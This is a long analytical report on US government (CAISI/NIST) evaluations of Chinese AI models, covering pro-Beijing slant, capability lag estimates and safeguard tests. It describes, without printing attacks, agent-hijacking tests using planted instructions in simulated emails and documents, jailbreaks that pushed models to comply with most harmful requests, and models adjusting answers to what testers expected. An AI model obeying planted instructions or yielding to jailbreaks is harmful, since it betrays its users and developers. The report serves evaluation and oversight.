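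Chinese models generally leaned further towards Beijing, but they varied. In Ozerov's chart, which appears to rank 25 models from most to least pro-China, the first six are Chinese, but MiMo V2.6 Pro, another Chinese model, comes below three American ones, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked whether China violates human rights, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash began its answer with "Yes". Some American models occasionally repeated party narratives, and OpenAI's latest image model was among the systems that inserted official terms implying that Taiwan belongs to China.

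The score also depended on how Vals AI asked. Telling a Chinese model that an American company was using it generally made its answers less favorable to Beijing. Running it inside software for coding agents seemed to have the same effect. Forcing models to answer yes or no changed the results, sometimes a great deal, and models more often reasoned about what answer the tester expected. CAISI avoided the problem with yes-or-no answers by using free responses, but its percentages still come from only one way of asking.

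Jennifer Pan, a Stanford political scientist who studies Chinese censorship, led a peer-reviewed study that supports CAISI's result for DeepSeek. She and a colleague from Princeton put 145 politically sensitive questions to four Chinese and five American models and repeated the experiment more than 100 times. *Inside the black box* (2026), a news report on the study, gives an inaccuracy rate of 22% for DeepSeek and at most 10% for the models from outside China. The ratio between these rates is just over two, compared with four in NIST's evaluation. Two other Chinese models, BaiChuan and ChatGLM, had a rate of 8%, so on this measure they did no worse than some of the American models. NIST was right to refer to "DeepSeek models" in this finding, which should not be extended to every Chinese developer.

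Other tests have produced much higher figures than CAISI's. The German company Aleph Alpha covered 967 sensitive topics and found that models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers only 17 to 41% of the time, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026). The two sets of results are compatible because Aleph Alpha counted every answer that fell short of balance, including evasions and refusals, while CAISI counted agreement with particular talking points. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), all six Chinese models failed a test on Taiwan's sovereignty, and two scored zero out of ten in both English and Chinese. Beijing allows no dissent on this subject, so a test limited to it will produce extreme results.

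American models also show the effect that CAISI found in Kimi. In *Model Audit*, a comparison of commercial models that includes GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, every model gave more favorable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Osmonbekov's *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (2026) reports the same for the older GPT-4o and Claude Opus. Waight and colleagues, whose 2026 study Ozerov cites, found this pattern for countries with little press freedom in general. Models probably show this slant in Chinese because much of the Chinese text they learn from was written under censorship. Ozerov found much larger differences between languages in Chinese models than in American ones, so training data is unlikely to explain all of the slant.

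### Does each new Chinese model follow the party more closely?

Remler writes that ideological alignment with the party "is deepening with every new model". US officials made a similar statement about each new version in their July 2025 memo. That was a fair description of DeepSeek at the time. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) found that DeepSeek's V3 gave complete answers to 52% of sensitive questions in Chinese, while the first version of R1, released a month later, did so for 30%. R1-0528, from May 2025, relied more on stock replies that read like party statements. On the Taiwan test, R1 scored zero out of ten in Chinese, compared with five for an earlier DeepSeek model.

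The trend did not continue through every later release. DeepSeek released V3.1 in August 2025, yet in December CAISI still named R1-0528 as the most censored Chinese model it had tested. Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November, only matched R1-0528 in Chinese. In Ozerov's chart from October 2026, R1 still ranks first, 21 months after its release, and DeepSeek's much newer V4.1 Flash ranks fifth.

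DeepSeek's newer models may also have become more restrictive by refusing to answer more often. ChinaFile reports that when University of Southern California researchers asked R1 more than 600 sensitive questions, it left fewer than 2% of them unanswered. Ozerov found that DeepSeek's latest model had a high refusal rate, while other recent Chinese models rarely refused. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models on 50 claims that were critical of China but grounded in fact, such as that the military violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests on harmless topics and 18% of those on the critical claims. Compliance dropped by 55 percentage points for V4 Pro, but by less than ten points for ten of the 19 models.

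A test that counts only agreement with talking points could score this change as an improvement. Remler's sentence is therefore true of DeepSeek's models up to May 2025, but not of "every new model."

### No score for Washington's narratives

CAISI has not published an equivalent test that asks models about American history and foreign policy and counts how often they repeat misleading claims by the US government. The 2 to 3% figure for American models measures how often they agree with Beijing.

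Outside researchers have partly filled this gap. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* also asked 100 questions on subjects sensitive in the United States, and none of the models stood out. But it compared each model with a group of mostly Western ones, so it would miss any American slant they all shared. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) scored 7,200 answers from R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high for Chinese propaganda and hostility to the United States, and R1 did worse. Scoring hostility to the United States doesn't detect American propaganda, though, because a model that flattered Washington would score very well. OpenAI's GPT-4o also did part of the grading, so one OpenAI model was helping to judge another.

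CAISI would find it harder to build an equivalent test for American propaganda. Beijing publishes an official line on most sensitive subjects, so a tester can list the talking points. American talking points are harder to list because administrations contradict their predecessors, and courts, Congress and newspapers publicly contradict the administration. The larger obstacle is that Commerce Department staff would have to list their own government's misleading claims and publish how often American products repeat them. It's hard to imagine any commerce secretary approving that list, but a university or a foreign institute could write it.

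The administration applies another political standard at home. On 23 July 2025, the same day the AI Action Plan was released, Trump signed an executive order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Under the order, federal agencies may buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, and it singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma to exclude. The Action Plan calls for removing that subject, climate change and misinformation from NIST's risk guide.

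Yaqiu Wang, a University of Chicago fellow who works on free expression, told ChinaFile that comparing Chinese censorship with the limits American companies set is a "false equivalence". She argues that American restrictions mostly serve safety and people can at least debate them in public, whereas the Chinese state imposes its restrictions and allows no appeal. She adds that censorship distorts the data a model learns from and so affects its answers on non-political subjects. CEIAS cites a 2025 study that gives this last point some support, as it found party slogans in R1's answers about culture and tourism.

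Wang is right about the source of the restrictions. An American developer can decline to sell to the government and train its model as it likes, while a Chinese developer that ignores the content rules can't legally offer its model to the Chinese public. The "woke AI" order narrows the difference somewhat, since it uses federal money to favor one side's idea of neutrality, but it doesn't restrict what companies sell to customers outside the government.

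Her argument is a good reason to test Chinese models for state propaganda first, but CAISI's score can't distinguish a slant that a government ordered from one that a model absorbed from its training data. GPT-5 also had a score on this scale, although no Chinese official had ordered OpenAI to slant its answers.

### Khanna asks where the score went

CAISI's 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro compared the model's capabilities with those of American models but included no alignment score. The omission is conspicuous because CAISI's 2025 report on earlier DeepSeek models had a full section on party narratives. CAISI and UK AISI's joint assessment of Kimi K3 was about hacking, so readers would not expect a propaganda score there.

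In a letter to Lutnick dated 13 August 2026, Khanna called the missing findings a "critical gap". He also asked why officials had reportedly blocked CAISI from publishing assessments, and gave Lutnick until 1 September to reply. Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP published the letter.

Khanna asked whether CAISI would run a wider test than the one it had dropped, covering Chinese models' ability to generate disinformation and propaganda of any kind as well as their agreement with party talking points. These are separate properties, because a model with no slant may still write excellent propaganda for anyone who requests it. American models can do this too. CAISI would have much less justification for testing only Chinese models for this ability than for testing only Chinese models for party narratives, because no Chinese content rule is involved.

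CAISI may have stopped running the narrative test, or it may have run it without publishing the results. The Action Plan allows either. An administration that only wanted to embarrass Chinese developers would have kept publishing the score, which had given it an easy headline in 2025. The omission therefore suggests another cause, such as a staff shortage or a wish to avoid offending Beijing. The latest official scores date from December 2025, and DeepSeek and Moonshot have since replaced the models tested.

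## How far behind are Chinese models, and who gains from the answer?

In May 2026 CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the best American models. The estimate is defensible, and independent researchers who used private benchmarks found a similar lag for open-weight models in general. Other methods put V4 Pro only two to six months behind, because the result depends on which abilities count and how score differences are converted into months. Both a large gap and a small one are politically useful in Washington, so it is hard to say whether political pressure would raise or lower the estimate.

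### From test scores to months

CAISI (2026) reported V4 Pro's results on nine benchmarks in five domains: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To combine them, it borrowed from item response theory, a statistical method for exams. A raw exam mark depends on both the student's ability and the questions' difficulty. Item response theory separates the two by estimating each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the full table of right and wrong answers. CAISI treated models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions.

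In the version CAISI chose, the probability that model i solves task j is

p = σ(θi − δj), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θi is the model's ability and δj is the task's difficulty. If they are equal, the model has a 50% chance of solving the task. The chance approaches 100% the further ability is above difficulty, and zero the further it is below. CAISI weighted the five domains equally, and the benchmarks equally within each domain.

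The results are easier to read as odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 50% chance is odds of 1, and a 90% chance is odds of 9. When two models attempt the same task, the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their ability, because the task's difficulty cancels out. CAISI reports ability on a scale like the Elo ratings in chess. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of success on the same task.

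GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, had a rating of 1260, and V4 Pro had 800. A 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task should be 10^(460/400), or about 14, times V4 Pro's. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, V4 Pro's odds are 1 to 14, so it succeeds about 7% of the time. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves 99% of the time, V4 Pro succeeds about 88% of the time.

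To convert the ratings into a lag in months, CAISI plotted them against release dates and found that V4 Pro matched GPT-5, an American model that was about eight months old. CAISI also fitted a straight line to each country's successive record-setting models, and the American line was roughly eight months ahead.

CAISI's margin of error for V4 Pro's rating is 28 points either way. If the American frontier rose from about 800 to 1260 in eight months, it gained nearly 60 points a month, so the margin changes the estimated lag by only about half a month either way. The choice of method can change the estimate by much more.

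### How close scores can hide a 14-to-1 gap

The scores on single benchmarks, in percent, often look much closer than the ratings:

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| Software | PortBench | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
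| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 79 | 63 | no result | 46 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |

V4 Pro ties GPT-5.5 on one mathematics contest and scores within seven points of it on both science tests and on SWE-bench Verified. Even on the hacking challenges, GPT-5.5's overall odds of success are only about five times V4 Pro's.

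This is compatible with 14-to-1 odds on each task, because most benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks. Suppose a test has 70 tasks so easy that both models solve them, 20 so hard that neither does, and 10 that GPT-5.5 solves half the time. GPT-5.5 would score 75 and V4 Pro about 71, because the large difference in ability affects only ten tasks. The three mathematics contests have very few tasks left that can separate these models. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in biology, where many tasks are no longer informative about the newest models and recent progress is concentrated in the difficult ones.

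Mixed difficulty explains only part of the table. V4 Pro scored higher than Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks, although its overall rating is 199 points lower. Under CAISI's formula, the abler model is more likely to solve every task, so Opus 4.6 should lead on all nine. Some of V4 Pro's leads are only one or two points and may be chance. But V4 Pro is clearly strong in mathematics and weak in hacking, and a formula that gives each model a single ability rating can't represent that. The eight-month gap is therefore an average over areas where V4 Pro is almost level with the frontier and areas where it is far behind.

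### Choices that change the lag

The size of GPT-5.5's lead over V4 Pro depends heavily on how the benchmarks are weighted. The lead is 14 percentage points if the nine scores are simply averaged, but 20 if the domains count equally. Counting the domains equally gives about half of the total weight to the three tests on which V4 Pro was furthest behind: the hacking challenges, the abstract puzzles and PortBench. The first two are the only benchmarks listed for their domains, so each counts for a fifth of the total, while PortBench counts for a tenth. The three mathematics contests share a fifth. These shares are approximate because CAISI's calculation also used some older benchmarks.

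Equal weights are a reasonable default, and an office concerned with national security has good reason to care about hacking, but a company that wants help with its accounts has much less. The hacking score is also partly an estimate, because CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the challenges and used its statistical model to fill in the rest.

Held-out tests also increase the measured lag. CAISI used two of them: its own PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, and a set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that few outsiders have seen. V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 5 points on the public SWE-bench Verified but by 16 on PortBench. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini has almost the same pair of scores as V4 Pro, so PortBench may be harder for weaker models from either country, and the wider gap doesn't show that DeepSeek trained its model on public test problems.

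*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks by the team behind the AI test WeirdML, provides the strongest outside support for CAISI's figure. It found open-weight models roughly 8 to 10 months behind closed ones on private benchmarks, but 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Including only Chinese open models gave much the same results.

They also gave two reasons why private tests may exaggerate the gap. The first is that testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose technical faults can lower the scores. CAISI avoided this by running V4 Pro on cloud servers it controlled. The second, which may still apply, is that puzzles sent to a closed model pass through its developer's service and could leak into later training, whereas DeepSeek doesn't see the puzzles when CAISI runs the model itself. CAISI calls its ARC-AGI-2 puzzles uncontaminated, but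 they are "semi-private", which means that some third parties may have seen them.

Agents also need a limit on how much they may read and write, which CAISI measures in tokens, the fragments of words that models process. It allowed one million weighted tokens per task on PortBench and the hacking challenges, and half a million on SWE-bench Verified. Tokens that a model writes count in full, new tokens that it reads count at 23%, and all tokens that it reads, including repeats, count at another 2%. An agent that writes 100,000 tokens and reads five million, of which 200,000 are new, uses 246,000 weighted tokens.

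Giving every model the same token limit is fair in one sense, but it penalizes a model that uses many tokens to reach the right answer and still costs little. A dollar limit would allow a low-priced model more attempts. CAISI lists token limits among the likely reasons that its SWE-bench scores tend to be lower than other testers'.

CAISI measures the lag from public release dates, which leaves out the months a company spends testing a finished model in private. If American companies hold their models back longer than Chinese companies do, the real lag is longer than eight months.

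The size of the gap also depends on who has just released a model. *Model Drop*, a newsletter, judged V4 close to the closed models available on 1 April 2026 but a generation behind those available on 23 April. CAISI's ratings show a similar effect. V4 Pro's odds are 14 times worse than GPT-5.5's, but only about three times worse than those of Opus 4.6, which came out two months before the evaluation.

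### What DeepSeek claimed

CAISI, not DeepSeek, calculated the two-month lag. It used DeepSeek's published scores, which CAISI said put V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek wrote that the model fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in reasoning, and that this suggested a lag of "approximately 3 to 6 months". It also rated the model slightly below the leading closed models on agent tasks.

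CAISI's and DeepSeek's estimates of the lag therefore differ by two to five months, not the six that CAISI's comparison implies. CAISI's wording made DeepSeek look more boastful than it was, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* then reported that DeepSeek itself presents the model as roughly on par with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, read DeepSeek's report as an admission of a three-to-six-month lag. It considered that broadly consistent with estimates of a seven-month American lead, and saw no evidence in V4 that Chinese companies were closing the gap.

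The Decoder was more suspicious of CAISI, which it said "likely has its own political agenda". It argued that CAISI portrayed a widening gap, while an index from the company Artificial Analysis showed a steady one. But CAISI did not say in its text that the gap was widening. It said the American frontier "tends to lead" by roughly eight months, and the notes *US vs China frontier model Elo over time*, which appear to describe CAISI's chart, found similar slopes for the two countries. The Decoder's comparison is more useful as a reminder that different benchmarks can give different results.

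### Independent estimates

Most of the independent estimates rely on two indexes. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), by a pseudonymous analyst, reports that the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index gives 58% of its weight to agents and short programming tasks. The analyst regards this index as a measure of everyday usefulness. Like CAISI, the research group Epoch AI uses item response theory for its Epoch Capabilities Index, but it also estimates how sharply each benchmark separates strong models from weak ones.

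The website *How far behind is open-source AI?* tracks open models on the first of these. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses a third measure, Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which keeps a common scale over time. Their estimates, with CAISI's and DeepSeek's, are:

| Model | Estimate by | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | CAISI's benchmarks | about 8 months |
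| DeepSeek V4 Pro | *DeepSeek-V4* | reasoning benchmarks | 3 to 6 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Intelligence Index | 2.2 months |
| Kimi K3 | *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* | Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Kimi K3 | Raschka | Progress Index | 95 days |
| Kimi K3 | *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
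| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Raschka | Progress Index | 64 days at release of the weights |

Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, is five weeks to five months behind American models, depending on the index. CAISI's eight-month estimate for V4 Pro is the longest lag in the table, but it is close to Epoch AI's average of seven months for Chinese models since 2023. The lags in Epoch AI's data range from four to 14 months.

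A single index can produce different estimates of how far behind open models are. Epoch AI found that since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been four months behind the closed frontier on average and eight index points below it. But eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out roughly eight months apart. At the frontier's usual pace of 14 points a year, eight points amounts to nearly seven months of progress. The estimates can differ because progress comes in jumps, so an open model can match a score that a closed model reached four months ago while the newest closed model is already much further ahead.

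The four-month figure measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. Policymakers often want to know how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level, which requires a forecast. Anthropic's Mythos Preview went to selected organizations in April 2026. The pseudonymous analyst forecast that matching it would take about 11 months on the trend for Chinese models as a whole, and nearly nine on the steeper trends of Moonshot and Z.ai. Both forecasts are longer than the analyst's backward-looking lags for Kimi K3.

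By late 2026 the gap was probably shorter than CAISI's figure for V4 Pro, at least on measures that favor everyday work. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Artificial Analysis gave Moonshot's model 55 points on its Intelligence Index on 23 October, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Raschka's figure of 64 days runs to 4 November, when Moonshot released the weights. By 3 December it had grown to 93 days, only because 29 more days had passed.

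American companies had also released new models by then. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put the model 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on the Intelligence Index in early December, compared with three in October. Artificial Analysis changes the index's tests between versions, so some of the increase may not reflect new models.

Raschka's results also show that part of the gap is between open and closed models rather than between countries. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December, about three months more than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

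### CAISI's safeguards and a result in DeepSeek's favor

CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance and did not select them based on the results. This safeguard is important because a tester who chooses benchmarks after seeing the results can produce almost any lag in the table above. Developers can choose this way when they publish their own scores. According to the pseudonymous analyst, 24 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot reported for Kimi K3 tested vision or work as an agent, and none tested hacking.

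CAISI's evaluation doesn't link to a dated list of the benchmarks, however, so readers have to take the commitment on trust. The commitment also covers the calculation but not every chart. One chart compares the benchmarks that DeepSeek selected with "benchmarks from CAISI's suite on which DeepSeek V4 lags". CAISI chose the latter by their results, which makes the contrast look sharper than it would with the whole suite.

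The other safeguard was to reproduce DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond. CAISI measured 90%, and DeepSeek had reported 90.1%. The match is good evidence that CAISI had installed the model correctly. But GPQA doesn't test the model as an agent, so the check can't show whether CAISI's agent software suited V4 Pro on the hacking and programming tasks, where the gaps are largest.

CAISI's cost finding is the best evidence that it was not just looking for bad news about DeepSeek. DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. CAISI listed this among its key findings, seven months after NIST announced that DeepSeek's older models cost more than comparable American ones.

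CAISI also chose a tough competitor. It excluded American models that performed significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini have similar overall ratings, 800 and 749. DeepSeek charges more than twice as much as OpenAI for new input. But it charges about a fifth as much for input its servers have already stored, and it also charges less for output. Agents reread the same material many times, so a low price for stored input can save a lot of money.

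CAISI's cost comparison counted only tasks that both models solved, which leaves out money spent on failures. It also excluded PortBench, because CAISI's cost method couldn't handle partial scores, and ARC-AGI-2, because of technical problems with the GPT-5.4 mini run. Despite these limits, the result gives businesses a reason to choose the Chinese model, and an office that only wanted to promote American products would have had a strong incentive to withhold it.

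### Why both a large and a small gap are useful

A large gap supports Lutnick's claim that American AI dominates, and it helps American companies sell their models abroad. It also helps defenders of export controls on advanced chips, who can argue that the controls are working. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, November 2026) linked those controls and a crackdown on distillation, the training of one model on another's answers, to a possible lag of up to nine months.

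A small gap makes China look more threatening and supports calls for tougher measures. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reported in July that new models from Moonshot and Alibaba had seemingly cut the American lead from months to weeks. Washington was debating whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models at home and how tightly to control access to American ones. Chow's newspaper, the South China Morning Post, belongs to Alibaba, which has an interest in appearing close to the frontier.

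Beijing also benefits from a small gap. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3%, the lowest on record. Western researchers have published similar percentages. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index gave 2.7%, and *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence gave 6% for June. These figures don't contradict a lag of several months. When both models score close to full marks, the percentage gap has to be small, as in CAISI's own mathematics results, where GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by an average of two points.

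The US government has used both arguments at once. In its first release on DeepSeek, NIST presented the company's models both as inferior and as a possible security risk. After evaluating Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, CAISI reported that the model still trailed the leading American ones but signaled "growing depth" in China's AI sector. A weaker product can still spread quickly and do harm, so both statements can be true. An official who can use either result has more reason to interfere with its presentation than with the measurement.

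The lag also matters to people who want American companies to slow down for safety's sake, since an eight-month lead would seem to give those companies more room to do so than a two-month lead. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that the present lag can't show how much room there is, because part of China's progress comes from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and other routes. They think the gap that matters is the one that would exist if American companies did slow down, and none of these indexes measures that.

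Any result has a political use, so the size of the lag is poor evidence of bias. Changes in method that consistently favored one conclusion would be better evidence. In July 2026, CAISI used the same formula to match GLM-5.2 to an American model about six months older, but it dropped ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles on which V4 Pro had done badly, from its benchmarks. If GLM-5.2 was also weak on those puzzles, dropping them made it look closer to the frontier.

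## Are American models held to the same standards?

CAISI runs American and Chinese models through mostly the same tests, but it publishes much more about the Chinese ones. In its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, the differences in setup are mostly defensible, although they make the results more useful for some readers' questions than for others. The gap in publication is harder to defend, because CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, probably most of them on American models, yet it appears to have published only two full reports on American models, both from late 2024.

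### How CAISI set up the GLM-5.2 tests

CAISI finished its assessment on 8 July, about three weeks after the model's release, and NIST put it online nine days later.

CAISI used the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services, because neither company releases the weights of those models. It downloaded GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's models from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. It didn't test Z.ai's own service or any other company's copy of GLM-5.2, and it warned that such tests could give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

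Several of CAISI's choices helped GLM-5.2. CAISI used Z.ai's recommended settings and, on the mathematics tests, a custom prompt from Z.ai. Scores on those tests were 5 to 10% lower without the prompt. CAISI ran a compressed version of the model, but apparently the same one that Z.ai gives its customers, and it reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that nothing had gone wrong. An evaluator who wanted GLM-5.2 to look weak could have left out the custom prompt, and few readers would have noticed.

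The treatment of safeguards is more complicated. A closed American model usually has system-level safeguards, the filters on its developer's service, as well as trained refusals, while the copy of GLM-5.2 that CAISI ran had only the refusals. CAISI left the trained refusals in place for every model but changed the filters from test to test:

| Test | Closed American models | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
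| Capabilities, including hacking skill | filters off | no filters |
| Agent hijacking and safeguards | filters on | no filters |

Switching the filters off makes the capability tests a fair comparison of what each model can do. Filters are likely to block many tasks on a hacking benchmark, and a blocked attempt would look like a lack of skill. GLM-5.2 has no such filters, so leaving them on for the other models would have made it look more capable by comparison.

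The resulting scores don't describe what an ordinary customer gets, though. On ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can turn known browser flaws into working attacks, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%. But the public can use GPT-5.5 only with its filters on. A criminal might get more help from GLM-5.2, despite its lower score, if GPT-5.5's filters kept blocking the work. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had the highest score, 57.2%, but Anthropic had restricted it to selected organizations.

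In the safeguard tests, CAISI compared the American services as offered to the public with GLM-5.2 as users would run it themselves. As in the first DeepSeek evaluation, this comparison is useful to a business choosing between a service and its own copy, but it can't show which developer trains its models more carefully. It is also of little use to customers of Z.ai's own service, which may have filters that CAISI never tested.

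CAISI already had versions of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 without filters for the capability tests. Asking those versions the safeguard questions as well would have shown how much of the American models' advantage came from training rather than from the filters.

CAISI described its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model, because it had tested only reworded requests, and people who host the weights can also remove the model's refusals.

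CAISI measured GPT-5.5's hacking ability in a version without filters and its safeguards in a version with them. The results therefore don't show that any single version is both much better at hacking than GLM-5.2 and better guarded, though a reader could easily combine them that way.

### A mixed result for Z.ai

No attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2 when CAISI tested its resistance to agent hijacking. CAISI used HijackEval, a private benchmark in which an agent works with simulated emails, calendars and documents, some of which contain planted instructions. For each model and scenario, CAISI used a practice set to find the most effective of 31 publicly available attacks, then used that attack in the real test.

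Developers can train a model to resist public attacks, so CAISI also used an automated system that keeps generating new attacks against the model being tested. GLM-5.2 resisted these longer than the other open-weight models did, but not as long as the closed American models. This second test used only one malicious task and one way of delivering it, and the American models ran with any filters their developers provide.

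These results aren't directly comparable with the 12-fold gap CAISI reported for DeepSeek's R1-0528, because the tests and developers are different. But they are a good reason not to treat vulnerability to hijacking as a general trait of Chinese models.

GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. But it refused none of the ten tasks in which CAISI asked it to build attacks as an agent without stating a malicious purpose, so a user who doesn't reveal their intentions can get a lot of help. Those tasks are ambiguous, because security researchers do the same work to find out how serious a flaw is.

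GLM-5.2's worst results were in biology, where it answered sensitive questions much more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI measured whether a model answered and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether the answer was correct. A detailed but wrong answer therefore counts against a model as much as a dangerous one. The scoring also treats every refusal as a success, although a biologist with a legitimate question might prefer a model that answers.

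These results don't fit the broader claims people in Washington make about Chinese models. In *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, published in Just Security after the GLM-5.2 assessment, a former State Department official wrote that Chinese models' safeguards are "consistently weak". The official's example was a DeepSeek model that complied with every request CAISI made for help with hacking and online scams. That description fits the DeepSeek model, but GLM-5.2 refused most of the malicious hacking requests.

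### From "shortcomings and risks" to "mixed"

NIST also presented the two evaluations differently. Its 2025 press release had the phrase "Finds Shortcomings and Risks" in the title and began with the areas in which DeepSeek lagged, followed by Lutnick's statement that American AI dominates. The later summary, *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026), began with the judgment that GLM-5.2 was probably at least as strong as any other open-weight model at the time of its release. It described the model's safeguards and security as "mixed" and included no statement from Lutnick or anyone else.

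CAISI says in the full assessment that GLM-5.2 is behind, but in the summary it only compares the model with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and leaves readers to work out the lag from the dates. CAISI also doesn't mention prices, downloads or national security in the summary, and the assessment includes no test of Communist Party narratives.

Better results explain some of this change. CAISI had little basis for calling GLM-5.2 "far more susceptible" to hijacking when no public attack had worked on it. But DeepSeek V3.1 also had good results, such as a general knowledge score within about a point of the best American models, and NIST left those results out of its key findings. So the style changed too, which shows that CAISI can write about a Chinese model without promoting American ones.

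CAISI was also fairly even-handed about Z.ai's claims. Z.ai had called GLM-5.2 the strongest open-source model for coding, with capability roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding and hacking, but found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a software benchmark that CAISI had built. PortBench is private, so Z.ai can't check the result.

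### More than 40 evaluations, two reports on American models

CAISI tests American models mainly under voluntary agreements with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in 2024, and the government has since renegotiated them to fit Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026.

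The figure of more than 40 completed evaluations comes from NIST's announcement of those agreements, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Some covered advanced models that were then unreleased. NIST doesn't list the evaluations or break them down by country, but it mentions the number while describing its work with American developers, so most of the models were probably American.

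Very few of these evaluations are public. Besides the two reports from 2024, CAISI had by then published three evaluations of Chinese models. Even if all five count towards the total, more than 35 remain unpublished. By August 2026, after the reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, Just Security counted five reports on Chinese models since January 2025.

CAISI publishes scores for American models, but mostly for comparison in its reports on Chinese ones. The GLM-5.2 assessment includes scores for GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on capabilities including hacking and mathematics, but its key findings are all about GLM-5.2.

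CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), wrote both 2024 reports jointly with UK AISI. One covers an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose safeguards did as badly as much of what CAISI later found in Chinese models. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested it with an attack that UK AISI had developed against the previous version. The upgraded model complied with 77.8% of requests from a public set of harmful questions on the first try and 97.8% within five tries. Another simple attack raised its compliance with harmful agent tasks from 12.9% to 84.4%. UK AISI concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop determined people from getting answers to malicious requests.

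The first pair of figures is in the same range as the 94% that CAISI reported for R1-0528 a year later. The tests used different questions and attacks, so the figures can't show which model was safer. But in both cases a known method got the model to answer most of the harmful requests.

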